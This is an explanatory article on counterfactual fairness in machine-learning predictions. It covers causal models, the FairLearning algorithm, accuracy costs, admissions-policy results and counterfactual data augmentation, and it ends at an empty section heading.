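# Counterfactual fairness and the causal model it requires: why data augmentation is hard to apply in practice

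## What does counterfactual fairness require of a prediction?

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for judging whether a prediction about a person discriminates. It comes from algorithmic fairness, the branch of machine learning research that studies how automated predictions treat people of different races, sexes and other social groups. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a prediction is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. The trait that separates the groups is the protected attribute, written A. To apply the criterion, a lender has to ask what its model would have predicted for a Black applicant if the same applicant had been white.

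Whether a prediction is counterfactually fair depends on what else would have been different if the person had another value of the protected attribute A. If the applicant had been white, they might have grown up in another neighbourhood, gone to another school and earned another salary. Working this out requires a causal model, which describes which traits affect which others, and how. Counterfactual data augmentation also requires one. This training method adds to the data a copy of each person as they would have been under another value of A, so somebody has to decide which other traits to change in the copy.

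### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Most people's first idea for making predictions fair is to remove race or sex from the data before training, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) points out that the EU's ban on gender-based insurance pricing works in much the same way, because a man and a woman with the same risk profile must pay the same premium.

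But other features carry much of the same information. A name on a CV can reveal a person's gender, and so can a browsing history, which is why *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls the approach ineffective. Such features are called proxies, and they can seem unrelated to the attribute. In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*). Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing loans gave weight to the "cohort default rate" of the applicant's college, an average that the US Department of Education produces for each institution. According to the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the legal document behind the settlement, this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white applicants.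 Earnest denies the allegations.

Not every gap of this kind is evidence of unfairness, though. UK car insurers have told their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, that they neither collect data on ethnicity nor use it in pricing. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales* (Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that average premiums nevertheless rise with an area's share of residents from minority ethnic backgrounds. In Luton the difference was almost £300. After the researchers adjusted for expected claims costs, age, rural or urban location and policy features, a gap of £28 remained on a premium of £627. Most of the gap therefore tracks insurers' estimates of risk. Whether that makes it fair depends on why the risk differs. The researchers did not investigate this, and they describe their analysis as descriptive, not causal.

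### Two criteria that do without a causal model

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. For two groups, and writing Ŷ for the prediction, this means

P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1).

A lender can check this condition using only a list of predictions and each person's group. But the condition concerns group totals, and *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives several examples in which it holds while the outcome for an individual is blatantly unfair. A lender could approve 30% of each group, choosing the best credit risks in one and choosing at random in the other. The approval rates would match, but a reliable borrower in the second group could be rejected while a riskier one was approved.

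Their own proposal, individual fairness, requires similar predictions for similar people, so it needs a measure of distance between any two people with respect to the task at hand. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) object that this only replaces the problem of defining fairness with the problem of defining a fair distance. Many features vary along with race or sex, so a distance that uses them can reintroduce discrimination. For example, two applicants may have the same salary, though one of them had to overcome prejudice to earn it. We can't tell from the data whether they should count as similar without some view of how salaries come about.

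### Causal models and counterfactuals

Kusner and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's framework for causal models, in which a model has three parts, written (U, V, F). V is the set of observed variables, which here are the protected attribute A and the person's other features X. U is the set of background variables, unobserved factors that nothing in V causes and that make individuals differ. F is a set of structural equations, one for each variable in V, that give the variable's value from its direct causes and its background variables. The full causal model also includes a probability distribution over U.

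The equations imply a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each direct cause to the variable that the equation determines. The models here have no cycles, so following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it. The descendants of A are all the variables that can be reached from A by following arrows forwards. In the graph A → X → Z, both X and Z are descendants of A, although A affects Z only through X.

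An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. In the model, this means replacing the variable's own equation with that value and leaving every other equation alone. Intervening differs from selecting people who already have the value. If a third factor influences both A and an outcome, people with different values of A will also differ in that factor, and comparing them mixes the two influences. An intervention on A cuts the link from the third factor to A, so only the effect of A remains.

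A counterfactual applies an intervention to one particular person. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give an example small enough to work by hand, inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority uses a model to predict from people's incomes how likely they are to have committed fraud, and an auditor wants to know whether the model discriminates by nationality. Nationality is 1 for a local and 0 for an immigrant, income runs on a scale from 0 to 1, and the assumed structural equation is

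Income = 0.5 + 0.2 × Nationality + U.

Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, and the model gives him a fraud probability of 0.2. Calculating what his income would have been if he were an immigrant takes three steps.

1. Abduction: use what is known about Bob to infer his background variable. Since 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.2 + U, his U is 0.2.
2. Action: intervene on the attribute, setting Nationality to 0.
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream with Bob's own U. His income comes out as 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

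Bob's counterfactual copy is therefore an immigrant with an income of 0.7. The model is fair to Bob only if it also gives that copy a fraud probability of 0.2.

Changing only "local" to "immigrant" in Bob's record would have produced an immigrant with an income of 0.9. Under the assumed equation, such a person has a U of 0.4, twice Bob's, so the altered record describes a different person. It would also have been useless as a test, because the fraud model uses only income. Changing the nationality could never change the model's output, even if the model strongly penalised the lower incomes that immigrants have.

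In this example, Bob's record determines U exactly. Often, though, many combinations of background factors could have produced the same record. Abduction then gives a probability distribution over U, so the counterfactual is also a distribution.

### The definition

Write Ŷ(a′, U) for the prediction that a person with background variables U would receive after an intervention setting A to a′. In this notation, which Loftus and colleagues use, Definition 5 of Kusner and colleagues calls a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every record with features x and attribute a,

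P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that the attribute can take.

Counterfactual fairness compares the prediction a person gets with the prediction they would have got under another value of A, given what can be inferred about their background variables. The two predictions must have the same distribution. The two sides of the equation differ only in the intervention on A. The terms to the right of the vertical bar are identical because both sides use the same evidence about the same person.

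The definition does not require a prediction to be accurate. Silva (2024) notes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that a predictor that flips a coin satisfies it. A perfect predictor, however, can fail. Suppose Y records whether a borrower defaults, and prejudiced employers keep some people of one race out of work, which makes them default more often. Race is then a cause of Y, so a model that predicted Y without error would reproduce that effect, and some borrowers would have received a different prediction had their race been different. Kusner and colleagues regard this as a strength of the criterion because recorded outcomes often reflect past discrimination.

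### One person in two worlds

Counterfactual fairness is a different condition from giving people with the same features the same prediction whatever their race, and the two can conflict. Kusner and colleagues show this with the equation X = A + U and a predictor Ŷ = λU, where λ is any number other than zero. The predictor is counterfactually fair because changing a person's A does not change their U. But if two people both have X = x, and one has A = a while the other has A = a′, then their values of U are x − a and x − a′, so their predictions differ by λ(a′ − a).

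Similarly, in the tax example, a local and an immigrant who both earn 0.9 have different background variables, 0.2 and 0.4 respectively. If U reflects something like skill or effort, the immigrant has more of it and reached the same income despite a disadvantage. A predictor based on U treats the two differently, and under this criterion it should. Silva describes a comparison at equal X as at best a comparison between two groups of people who happen to share that value. The same person would not, in general, have had the same X in both worlds.

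Averages can also hide unfairness. Loftus and colleagues describe a case in which a background variable U equals 0 or 1 with equal probability. The prediction equals the attribute A if U is 1, and 1 − A if U is 0. Half the population would get a positive prediction if everyone had A = 0, and half would if everyone had A = 1. Yet every person would have received the opposite prediction under the other value of A. The unfairness to one half of the population cancels the unfairness to the other half, so comparing group averages cannot detect it.

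A counterfactually fair predictor also satisfies demographic parity if a person's record determines their background variables exactly and the predictor uses only those variables and others that are statistically independent of A. Silva argues that, outside special cases, neither counterfactual fairness nor demographic parity implies the other.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, find it ambiguous whether Definition 5 operates at the level of the individual. On one reading, changing the protected attribute must leave the prediction the same for every possible value of U. On another, the prediction may change for particular values of U, as long as the differences average out to zero across all the values compatible with a person's record. Silva, one of the original definition's four authors, replies that the readings differ only in "essentially useless scenarios",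 such as a predictor that adds separate random noise in each world.

Silva seems to be right about most models in use. A trained model usually returns one prediction for each record, so the left-hand side of the definition puts all its probability on a single value. The right-hand side can match it only if almost every U compatible with the record gives that same value, which leaves no differences to average out.

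### Predicting from what the attribute does not affect

It follows from the definition that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses neither A nor any variable that descends from A (Kusner and colleagues, Lemma 1).

Let W be any variable that is not a descendant of A. Both sides of the definition condition on the same record, so abduction gives the same distribution for U on both sides. For a fixed value of U, we compute W using its own equation, the equations for its direct causes, the equations for their causes, and so on back. A never appears in these steps, because there would then be a path of arrows from A to W, and W would be a descendant. An intervention on A replaces only the equation for A, so W has the same value whether A is a or a′. This is true for every value of U and for all the non-descendants at once, so any function of them is also unchanged, and its distribution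 is the same on both sides, as the definition requires.

The background variables U are non-descendants of the protected attribute because nothing in V causes them. Any function of U is therefore counterfactually fair, which matters a lot in practice because U usually contains the useful information.

A variable that is not a descendant of A, such as a cause of A, can still correlate with it. For example, a person's race does not affect their mother's race, so the lemma permits a predictor that uses the mother's race, which looks absurd. Kusner and colleagues answer that the fault would lie in the choice of protected attributes, which should include the mother's race. Silva adds that the definition does not determine which attributes to protect, so someone has to decide that before applying it.

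### The red car

A fair predictor can sometimes use A or its descendants, although Lemma 1 might suggest otherwise. The best-known example in the original paper shows this. A car insurer wants to predict accident rates, Y. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. The insurer cannot observe aggressiveness, U, but it can observe a car's colour, X. Colour also depends on race, A. Members of one race are more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. The graph is A → X ← U → Y.

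Suppose the equations are linear:

X = αA + βU and Y = γU,

with none of the coefficients equal to zero and A independent of U. If the insurer deletes race and fits a regression of accidents on colour alone, the prediction is Ŷ = λX, where

λ = βγ Var(U) / (α² Var(A) + β² Var(U)).

This is not zero, because the insurer can learn something about aggressiveness from colour. But the predictor is unfair because X contains αA, so changing a driver's race from a to a′ shifts the prediction by λα(a′ − a) without changing the driver's aggressiveness.

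If the insurer includes race in the regression, the coefficients come out as γ/β for colour and −αγ/β for race. Substituting the equation for X gives

Ŷ = (γ/β)(αA + βU) − (αγ/β)A = γU.

The two terms in A cancel, leaving the driver's aggressiveness times its true effect on accidents. Changing the driver's race does not alter this product.

Suppose α, β and γ are all 1, U has a variance of 1, and the population is split evenly between A = 0 and A = 1, so that A has a variance of 0.25. The regression on colour alone then has λ = 1/1.25 = 0.8, and two equally aggressive drivers of different races get predictions 0.8 apart. The regression on both variables has coefficients of 1 on X and −1 on A, so its prediction is X − A, which equals U.

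A red car is weaker evidence of aggressive driving when its owner belongs to a group that likes red cars anyway, and the insurer needs to know the driver's race to correct for this. Even though race had no effect on accidents in this example, leaving it out made the prediction unfair, and the unfairness went away once race was included.

This does not make it safe to include race in every regression. Kusner and colleagues also consider a city that predicts arrests (Y) from where people live (X). Segregated housing means that race affects location, and heavier policing in some places means that location affects arrests. The graph has one more arrow than before, from X to Y, and the equation for arrests becomes Y = γU + θX. A regression on both X and A now gives

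Ŷ = (γ + βθ)U + αθA,

and the last term depends on race. One extra arrow has made the same procedure unfair.

### How much causal knowledge this takes

The examples require very different amounts of knowledge. Suppose the tax authority also holds each person's date of birth. Nationality doesn't affect when a person was born, so by Lemma 1 the authority can use the date in any way it likes. It doesn't need an equation for dates of birth or a distribution for the background variables behind them. Loftus and colleagues make this point about non-descendants in general. With twenty features, the authority has to answer twenty yes-or-no questions about whether nationality affects each feature, directly or through something else.

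If the authority knows that income descends from nationality, it knows not to use income as it stands, but calculating that Bob's income as an immigrant would be 0.7 also requires the coefficient of 0.2 and the assumption that U is simply added on. If the coefficient were 0.1, Bob's U would be 0.3 and his income as an immigrant would be 0.8, although the graph would still be a single arrow from nationality to income. Computing what a person's record would have been therefore requires the full causal model: the graph, the structural equations and, wherever a record leaves U uncertain, the distribution of the background variables.

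The yes-or-no questions are often not enough. Kusner and colleagues warn that in many problems few observed features, if any, are unaffected by race or sex, and *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) repeats the warning. A lender in that position has little or nothing to predict from unless it commits to equations for how race or sex affects the features.

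## How is a counterfactually fair predictor built, and what does it cost?

If nearly all of a lender's features are causal descendants of race, the lender can still predict from the background variables U, but it has to estimate them first. Kusner and colleagues propose a procedure called FairLearning, which estimates each person's U from their record and then trains an ordinary predictor on the estimates.

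### The FairLearning algorithm

FairLearning needs a causal model and a training set in which each person has an attribute a, features x and an outcome y. The algorithm does not learn or check the causal model. It runs as follows.

1. For each person, draw m samples of U from P(U | x, a), the distribution of the background variables given the record. This is abduction. Where no formula for the distribution exists, Kusner and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that draw approximate samples from distributions too awkward to calculate directly.
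2. Replace the person's row in the data with m rows. Each repeats the same a, x and y and adds one sampled value of U.
3. Fit a predictor to the enlarged dataset by minimising its error in predicting y. It can be a logistic regression, a neural network or anything else, but its only inputs are U and the features that do not descend from A.
4. For a new person, work out the distribution of U from their record, average the predictor's output over it, and report the average.

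The predictor therefore uses the attribute and its descendants only as evidence about U. Abduction does not use the outcome y. A lender can use past defaults to fit the causal model, but it cannot use a new applicant's outcome to infer their U, because it does not yet know whether they will default.

Kusner and colleagues call the result of step 2 an "augmented dataset", which is easy to confuse with the result of counterfactual data augmentation. With m = 10, Bob, the local with an income of 0.9 in the tax example, becomes ten rows. All ten describe a local with an income of 0.9, and only the sampled U can vary between them. Counterfactual data augmentation would instead add a row for Bob as an immigrant with an income of 0.7.

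### Three levels of assumption

How much the modeller must know depends on what goes into the predictor. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels, each requiring stronger assumptions than the last.

At Level 1, the predictor uses only observed features that do not descend from A. The modeller needs to know only which features those are. There is no U to estimate, so FairLearning reduces to ordinary training on fewer columns.

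At Level 2, the modeller postulates hidden variables that help to cause the observed ones. The modeller must decide what the hidden variables are, how they are distributed, which features they affect and what form those relationships take. The relationships can involve chance. For example, a student who knows more will probably get a higher exam score, but knowledge doesn't fully determine the score, so the modeller can infer only a distribution over the student's knowledge from their record.

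At Level 3, the equations are fully deterministic. A common choice is an additive error model, in which each feature equals a function of its direct causes plus an error term. The modeller can then calculate the error by subtraction, as in Bob's case, and use it as an input. Kusner and colleagues say this level gives the fair predictor the most information. It also requires the strongest assumptions, because the modeller has to believe that the error term would have been exactly the same had the person belonged to another group.

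### Predicting grades at law school

The original paper tests Levels 2 and 3 on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The survey records each student's race, sex, entrance exam score (LSAT), grade-point average from before law school (GPA) and first-year average grade (FYA). The task is to predict FYA without unfairness by race or sex.

Kusner and colleagues could not use Level 1 because they believe that race and sex affect LSAT, GPA and FYA, which leaves no observed feature to predict from.

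For Level 2 they postulate a hidden variable K, the student's knowledge. In their graph, arrows run from race, sex and K to each of the three scores. Race and sex have no arrows to K. The equations are

K ~ Normal(0, 1)

GPA ~ Normal(b₁ + k₁K + r₁Race + s₁Sex, σ)

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + k₂K + r₂Race + s₂Sex))

FYA ~ Normal(k₃K + r₃Race + s₃Sex, 1)

where the second number in each normal distribution describes its spread, and the Poisson is a standard distribution for counts. They fit the model to the training data, infer K for each student and predict FYA from K alone. This predictor is called Fair K.

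The model has no arrow from race to K, so if unequal schooling has affected what students know, the model can represent that only as an effect on their scores. K is then better understood as whatever GPA, LSAT and FYA have in common after the average effects of race and sex are removed.

The Level 3 model drops K and gives each score an additive error:

GPA = b₁ + r₁Race + s₁Sex + e₁

LSAT = b₂ + r₂Race + s₂Sex + e₂

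FYA = b₃ + r₃Race + s₃Sex + e₃

The errors e₁ and e₂ must be independent of race and sex, though they may correlate with each other. To estimate them, Kusner and colleagues regress GPA and LSAT on race and sex and take the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted scores. They then predict FYA from the two residuals and call the resulting predictor Fair Add.

In effect, Fair Add compares students with the average for their own race and sex. Suppose the average GPA is 3.4 in one group and 3.1 in another. A student with a GPA of 3.3 has a residual of −0.1 in the first group and +0.2 in the second, so Fair Add treats the student in the second group as the stronger candidate.

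Kusner and colleagues trained the models on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest. The table lists each model's root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures the typical size of a prediction error and gives extra weight to large errors.

| Model | Inputs | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
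| Fair K (Level 2) | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

Fair Add's error is about 5% larger than that of the model that uses all the variables, and Fair K's is about 6% larger. Fair Add does better than Fair K because it assumes more, which gives it two exact residuals for each student. These carry more information about the student than one uncertain estimate of K.

Kusner and colleagues also tested whether the Full and Unaware models are counterfactually fair. This requires the scores students would have had if their race or sex had been different, which no survey can measure. So they assumed the Level 2 model was true, fitted it, and used it to generate scores under each student's real race and sex and under other values. Changing race shifted the predictions of both models, though the Unaware model's shifted less. Changing sex made little difference to either, because the fitted Level 2 model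 has only a weak link from sex to GPA and LSAT.

A fair objection is that such a test assumes the thing most in doubt. Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers usually assess causal methods on simulations in which the assumptions hold, to see how the methods behave with limited data. That is a reasonable defence of the algorithm, but it gives an admissions office no reason to think that Fair K would treat real applicants fairly, particularly as the survey covers only people a law school had already admitted.

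### The smallest possible loss of accuracy

In *Towards Counterfactual Fairness Through Auxiliary Variables*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024) call Fair K widely adopted but warn that it can lose considerable accuracy because it does not fully use the background variables. This raises the question of how much of the loss comes from the particular model and how much from the criterion itself.

*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives the part of the accuracy loss that no method can avoid. It assumes that A takes two values, that A is independent of U, and that a person's record determines their U exactly. Each record then has exactly one counterfactual copy, and a fair predictor must give the record and its copy the same prediction.

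Write m(x, a) for the most accurate prediction without any fairness requirement, which is the average outcome among people with that record. Let x′ be the features the person would have had under the other value, a′. The most accurate fair predictor is

Ŷ(x, a) = P(A = a) · m(x, a) + P(A = a′) · m(x′, a′).

Among people who share a value of U, some have A = a and the rest have A = a′, in the same proportions as the whole population, because A is independent of U. A fair predictor must give all of them the same prediction. The prediction that minimizes squared error is their average outcome, which is what the formula calculates. Zhou and colleagues prove the same result for cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for predicted probabilities.

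Suppose 80% of the population are locals, and the tax authority's model gives Bob a fraud probability of 0.2 and his counterfactual copy 0.3. Bob's fair prediction is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.22. An immigrant with the same U as Bob would also get 0.22, because their counterfactual copy is a local with an income of 0.9, so the sum has the same two terms.

The authority could apply this formula to a model it already has, without retraining it. Zhou and colleagues show that the result is fair however bad the original model is, as long as the counterfactual copies are correct. Causal knowledge is needed only to compute the copies.

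Their second theorem gives the cost. With squared error, the best fair predictor's error exceeds the best unrestricted predictor's by

Var(A) · E[(E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²],

where the outer average is over U. The expression inside the brackets is the difference that the attribute makes to the outcome for people with the same background variables. If it is zero for everyone, fairness costs nothing. With cross-entropy, the cost is the conditional mutual information I(A; Y | U), which measures how much A reveals about Y once U is known.

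In the red car example, fairness doesn't reduce accuracy, because race does not affect accidents and the most accurate predictor, γU, is already fair. In the policing example, race affects arrests through location, so recorded arrests differ by αθ between people of different races with the same U. Requiring fairness there increases the mean squared error by Var(A)α²θ². If every coefficient is 1 and the two groups are the same size, the increase is 0.25. Recorded arrests are then 2U for one group and 2U + 1 for the other, and the best fair predictor gives everyone 2U + 0.5, so it is off by 0.5 for each person.

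### Using the descendants after all

In *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023) propose another way to keep features that descend from A. They infer a person's U, compute the person's features under every other value of A, and combine the real and counterfactual features using a symmetric function, meaning one that gives the same result whatever the order of its inputs. The simplest choice is an average. The predictor's inputs are this combination and U. For Bob, they would be 0.8, the average of 0.9 and 0.7, and his U of 0.2. If Bob had been an immigrant, his real feature would have been 0.7 and his counterfactual one 0.9, so the predictor's inputs would have been the same. Any predictor trained on such inputs is therefore counterfactually fair.

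When the equations are known exactly, this average gives the predictor no information that FairLearning lacks, because it is itself a function of U (in Bob's case, 0.6 + U). It can still help a simple model, such as a linear regression, that could not learn a complicated function of U. The same applies to the formula from Zhou and colleagues. Under their assumptions, it equals the average outcome given U, which FairLearning would also reach with enough data and a flexible enough predictor. The differences between these methods are practical, but they can be large. In simulations where every method had the true counterfactuals, Zhou and colleagues found that all three were perfectly fair and that their own made the smallest errors.

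Zuo and colleagues tested their method on the Adult dataset, census-type records of 65,123 people, with sex as the protected attribute and an income above $50,000 as the outcome. They assumed a causal graph and trained a neural network to estimate its equations. A standard logistic regression was 81.7% accurate, and switching a person's sex in the causal model changed the regression's output by 0.229 on average. Using only variables that do not descend from sex lowered accuracy to 78.6%. The symmetric method was 79.3% accurate, and its output changed by 0.016 on average.

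On the law school data, with sex again as the attribute and the same type of graph, the method worked much less well. The average shift fell only from 0.134 to 0.108, when in theory it should have fallen to zero. This is probably because the network's estimates of U and of the counterfactual features were imperfect, which the proof does not allow for. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like the ones they compare it with, needs a known causal model and that several models can fit the same data.

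### When a fair policy is worse for everyone

A college's aim in admissions is to enroll students who will graduate, and perhaps a diverse student body, rather than to make accurate predictions. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens to such goals when a decision rule must satisfy a causal definition of fairness.

In the main example, a college can admit at most a share b of applicants and sees only their race and test score. Each decision maker values an applicant by the probability that the applicant would graduate if admitted, plus a bonus λ if the applicant belongs to an underrepresented group. Decision makers can disagree about the size of λ, which may be zero. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if there is another policy within the same limit that every decision maker prefers.

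Their Theorem 1 states that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. The theorem also covers several related definitions. It has three main conditions:

- The decision makers must agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. They can differ only over how to trade one group off against another.
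- The value of applicants must vary smoothly, with no large clusters of people who have exactly the same value.
- "Almost every" allows for exceptions, but they are so rare that someone who picked a distribution at random would have zero probability of hitting one.

The proof starts from the fact that every undominated policy sets a cut-off for each group and admits everyone above their group's cut-off. A fairness requirement and the limit on places are enough to determine the cut-offs. Fairness then imposes further conditions, which those cut-offs could meet only by coincidence.

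The third condition deserves some caution because real populations aren't drawn at random, and modellers tend to choose simple equations, which are the kind of special case that "almost every" excludes.

In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, Nilforoshan and colleagues found that the best counterfactually fair policy was a lottery that admitted every applicant with the same probability b, whatever their score. Other policies would have produced both more graduates and more students from the underrepresented group.

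Their Theorem 2 explains the lottery. Some applicant has the highest probability of admission. Counterfactual fairness requires this probability to equal the average probability that applicant would have had in the other group, taken over all the scores they might have got there. But an average can equal the maximum only if everything in it equals the maximum. If every score was possible there, everyone in the other group must have the top probability too, and the same reasoning in reverse extends this to everyone in the first group. Adding a feature that race does not affect, such as age, would help only a little, because the college could then admit people by age but still not by test score.

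This argument fails if race changes every applicant's score by the same number of points, c. Each applicant then has only one possible counterfactual score, and a policy with cut-offs c points apart is fair. Fair Add makes a similar assumption, because its equations shift every student's GPA by the same amount for a given change of race. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects would be unusual, because race probably affects test scores in complex ways that differ from person to person.

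So the college must either assume a uniform shift and get a useful rule from an equation that is probably false, or accept that the counterfactual scores are uncertain and end up with a lottery. FairLearning does not avoid this problem at Level 2. Its guarantee holds for a function of U, but its output is an average calculated from a person's record. When the record leaves U uncertain, that average can change with the person's race.

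### Is the recorded outcome the right yardstick?

Accuracy measures how well a model predicts the recorded outcome, which may reflect past discrimination. A model that predicts arrests less well may be no worse at predicting crime. If so, the 0.25 in the policing example is not a real drawback.

Anthis and Veitch (2023) prove a version of this reply in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. Suppose a bank has data only on its own customers, and both finances and race affect who becomes a customer. Among those customers, race and repayment can be correlated even though race has no effect on repayment. They show that the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor on the bank's skewed data is the most accurate predictor of any kind in the unselected population. A similar result holds when the outcome affects who is in the data, as when people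 with a disease are more likely to have lab tests, provided that the outcome is equally common in the selected and unselected populations.

These results assume that the attribute has no effect on the outcome. They also don't cover mismeasured outcomes, such as arrests standing in for crime, where they seem most needed. For such outcomes, Anthis and Veitch find no straightforward conditions under which the fair predictor is the most accurate, because that depends on how the true outcome turns into the recorded one.

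Sometimes the outcome is recorded accurately and fairness does cost money. If customers avoid businesses owned by women, those businesses will fail more often, and a bank that ignores this will lose money. Kusner and colleagues accept that this may sound unfair to banks, but they believe that fair lending could increase the number of successful businesses owned by women and so weaken the discrimination in the long run. They present no evidence for this.

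The biased-outcome reply to Nilforoshan and colleagues is weaker than it first appears. If graduation is a biased measure of merit, a policy that produces fewer graduates may not be worse, but their theorem applies to any set of goals that meets its conditions. If a college replaced graduation with a better measure, a counterfactually fair policy would almost always be dominated on the new goals too. A better reply is that the theorem counts only the value of the people admitted. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to treat a person differently because of their race has a concern that none of the theorem's decision makers share.

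Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, argue that a concern like this should be part of the goal. They point out that restricting the allowed policies already changes the goal, because it amounts to giving the forbidden policies a value of minus infinity, and they would rather make the change explicitly.

Jørgensen and colleagues also show that counterfactual fairness can permit unfair policies. In their example, an employer wants as many satisfied customers as possible, and customer satisfaction depends on the quality of a worker's output and the hours they work. The protected attribute is parental leave, which reduces hours. Future leave doesn't affect the contents of a job application today, so every policy based on applications is counterfactually fair, even one that uses age and gender to guess who will take leave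 and rejects those applicants. Jørgensen and colleagues would change the employer's goal by replacing hours worked with hours relative to what is expected given the person's leave. An employer that knows the quality of an applicant's work then gains nothing by guessing whether they will take leave. The employer must still decide whether quality of work is a legitimate basis for hiring, which the researchers regard as a matter of domain knowledge and ethical judgement.

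## What does data augmentation have to know about each person?

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the training data, whereas FairLearning, the procedure from Kusner and colleagues, restricts the model's inputs. The modeller pairs each record with its counterfactual copy, gives both the same outcome, and trains an ordinary model on the doubled dataset. Because the two records differ only in the protected attribute A and whatever A affects, the model should learn to ignore those differences.

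*Contrastive Examples for Addressing the Tyranny of the Majority* (Sharmanska, Hendricks and colleagues, 2020) calls such a dataset "ideal". If an employer invited a woman to an interview, the dataset also contains a male version of her who was also invited. Each outcome then appears equally often in both groups, so the outcome is independent of A in the new data.

The hard part is making the copy. For tabular data, in which each record is a row with one column per feature, there are three main ways to do it:

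- Attribute flipping changes the recorded value of A and leaves every other column as it was.
- A modeller with a full causal model can calculate the copy by abduction, action and prediction, as in Bob's case.
- A modeller with only a causal graph can train neural networks to stand in for the missing equations and generate copies from them.

There are also generators that need no graph.

### A small example

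Suppose that A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, that U has a standard normal distribution and is independent of A, and that

X = 2A + U and Y = X + noise.

X could be a borrower's income and Y the amount they repay, both in convenient units. A affects repayment only through income.

An ordinary least-squares regression of Y on X and A gives Ŷ = X, because A adds no information once X is known. This predictor is not counterfactually fair, because if a person's A had been 1 instead of 0, their X would have been 2 higher, and so would their prediction. This change in the prediction is called the shift, and it is zero for a counterfactually fair predictor.

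### Flipping only the attribute

A borrower with A = 0 and U = 0.5 has an income of 0.5. Flipping adds a row with A = 1 and the same income and repayment. In both rows, repayment equals income plus noise. This is true of every pair, so least squares on the doubled data again gives Ŷ = X, with a shift of 2.

Flipping can help when the original model uses A directly, but it helps no more than deleting A, the approach known as fairness through unawareness. After flipping, every combination of X and Y appears once with A = 0 and once with A = 1, so A carries no information about Y and the best predictor ignores it. Suppose the outcome also depended on A directly, with Y = X + 2A + noise. The ordinary regression would give X + 2A, with a shift of 4. The regression on flipped records would give 1.5X + 0.5, with a shift of 3. The coefficient on X rises from 1 to 1.5 because X now serves as a proxy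 for A.

*CAFP* (2026) flips the attribute at prediction time instead. It runs a trained model on a person's record with each value of A and averages the two outputs. For the model X + 2A, the average is X + 1. This removes the direct dependence on A but leaves the dependence through X, so the prediction still shifts by 2 when A changes. Averaging does better than data augmentation here because the model is already trained and cannot put more weight on X to compensate.

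Flipping a person's protected attribute A gives a correct counterfactual copy only if A affects no other feature. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) calls this assumption unrealistic. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) points out that in lending data, changing an applicant's race while keeping their zip code can produce a combination that rarely or never occurs in the real population.

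*TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026) measured how often this happens by extracting patterns from several datasets and checking whether altered records still fitted them. Its method flips an attribute only if it has little mutual information with any other feature, meaning that it reveals little about each one. Flipping race in the Adult income data broke no patterns. In a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, sex and age also met this condition, but only 45% of the records with sex flipped and 43% of those with age flipped still fitted the patterns. Flipped records can therefore look unrealistic even when A is only weakly linked to each single feature.

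A realistic record can still be an incorrect copy. In the small example, an income of 1 is equally common in both groups, so flipping A from 0 to 1 for someone with that income, and leaving the income unchanged, produces a realistic record. But this person's income under A = 1 would have been 3.

Researchers still use flipping because it requires no causal knowledge. In *Prediction Sensitivity*, Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022) tested a score that warns when a deployed model's prediction is probably unfair to an individual. They needed a fair model for comparison. With simulated data, they could generate a version without bias and train the fair model on that. They could not do this for Adult or for COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, because nobody knows the true causal model behind either. Instead, they added a flipped copy of every record, with the same outcome as the original, and trained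 the comparison model on the doubled dataset.

Models trained on the flipped data scored much better on measures of fairness between groups. But Maughan and colleagues acknowledge job category in the Adult data probably correlates with gender, so the comparison model could still discriminate through it. Their warning score worked less well on real datasets than on simulated ones, and they suspect flipping may be partly responsible. Where the score and the comparison model disagreed, the score may have been right.

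### Copies from a correct causal model

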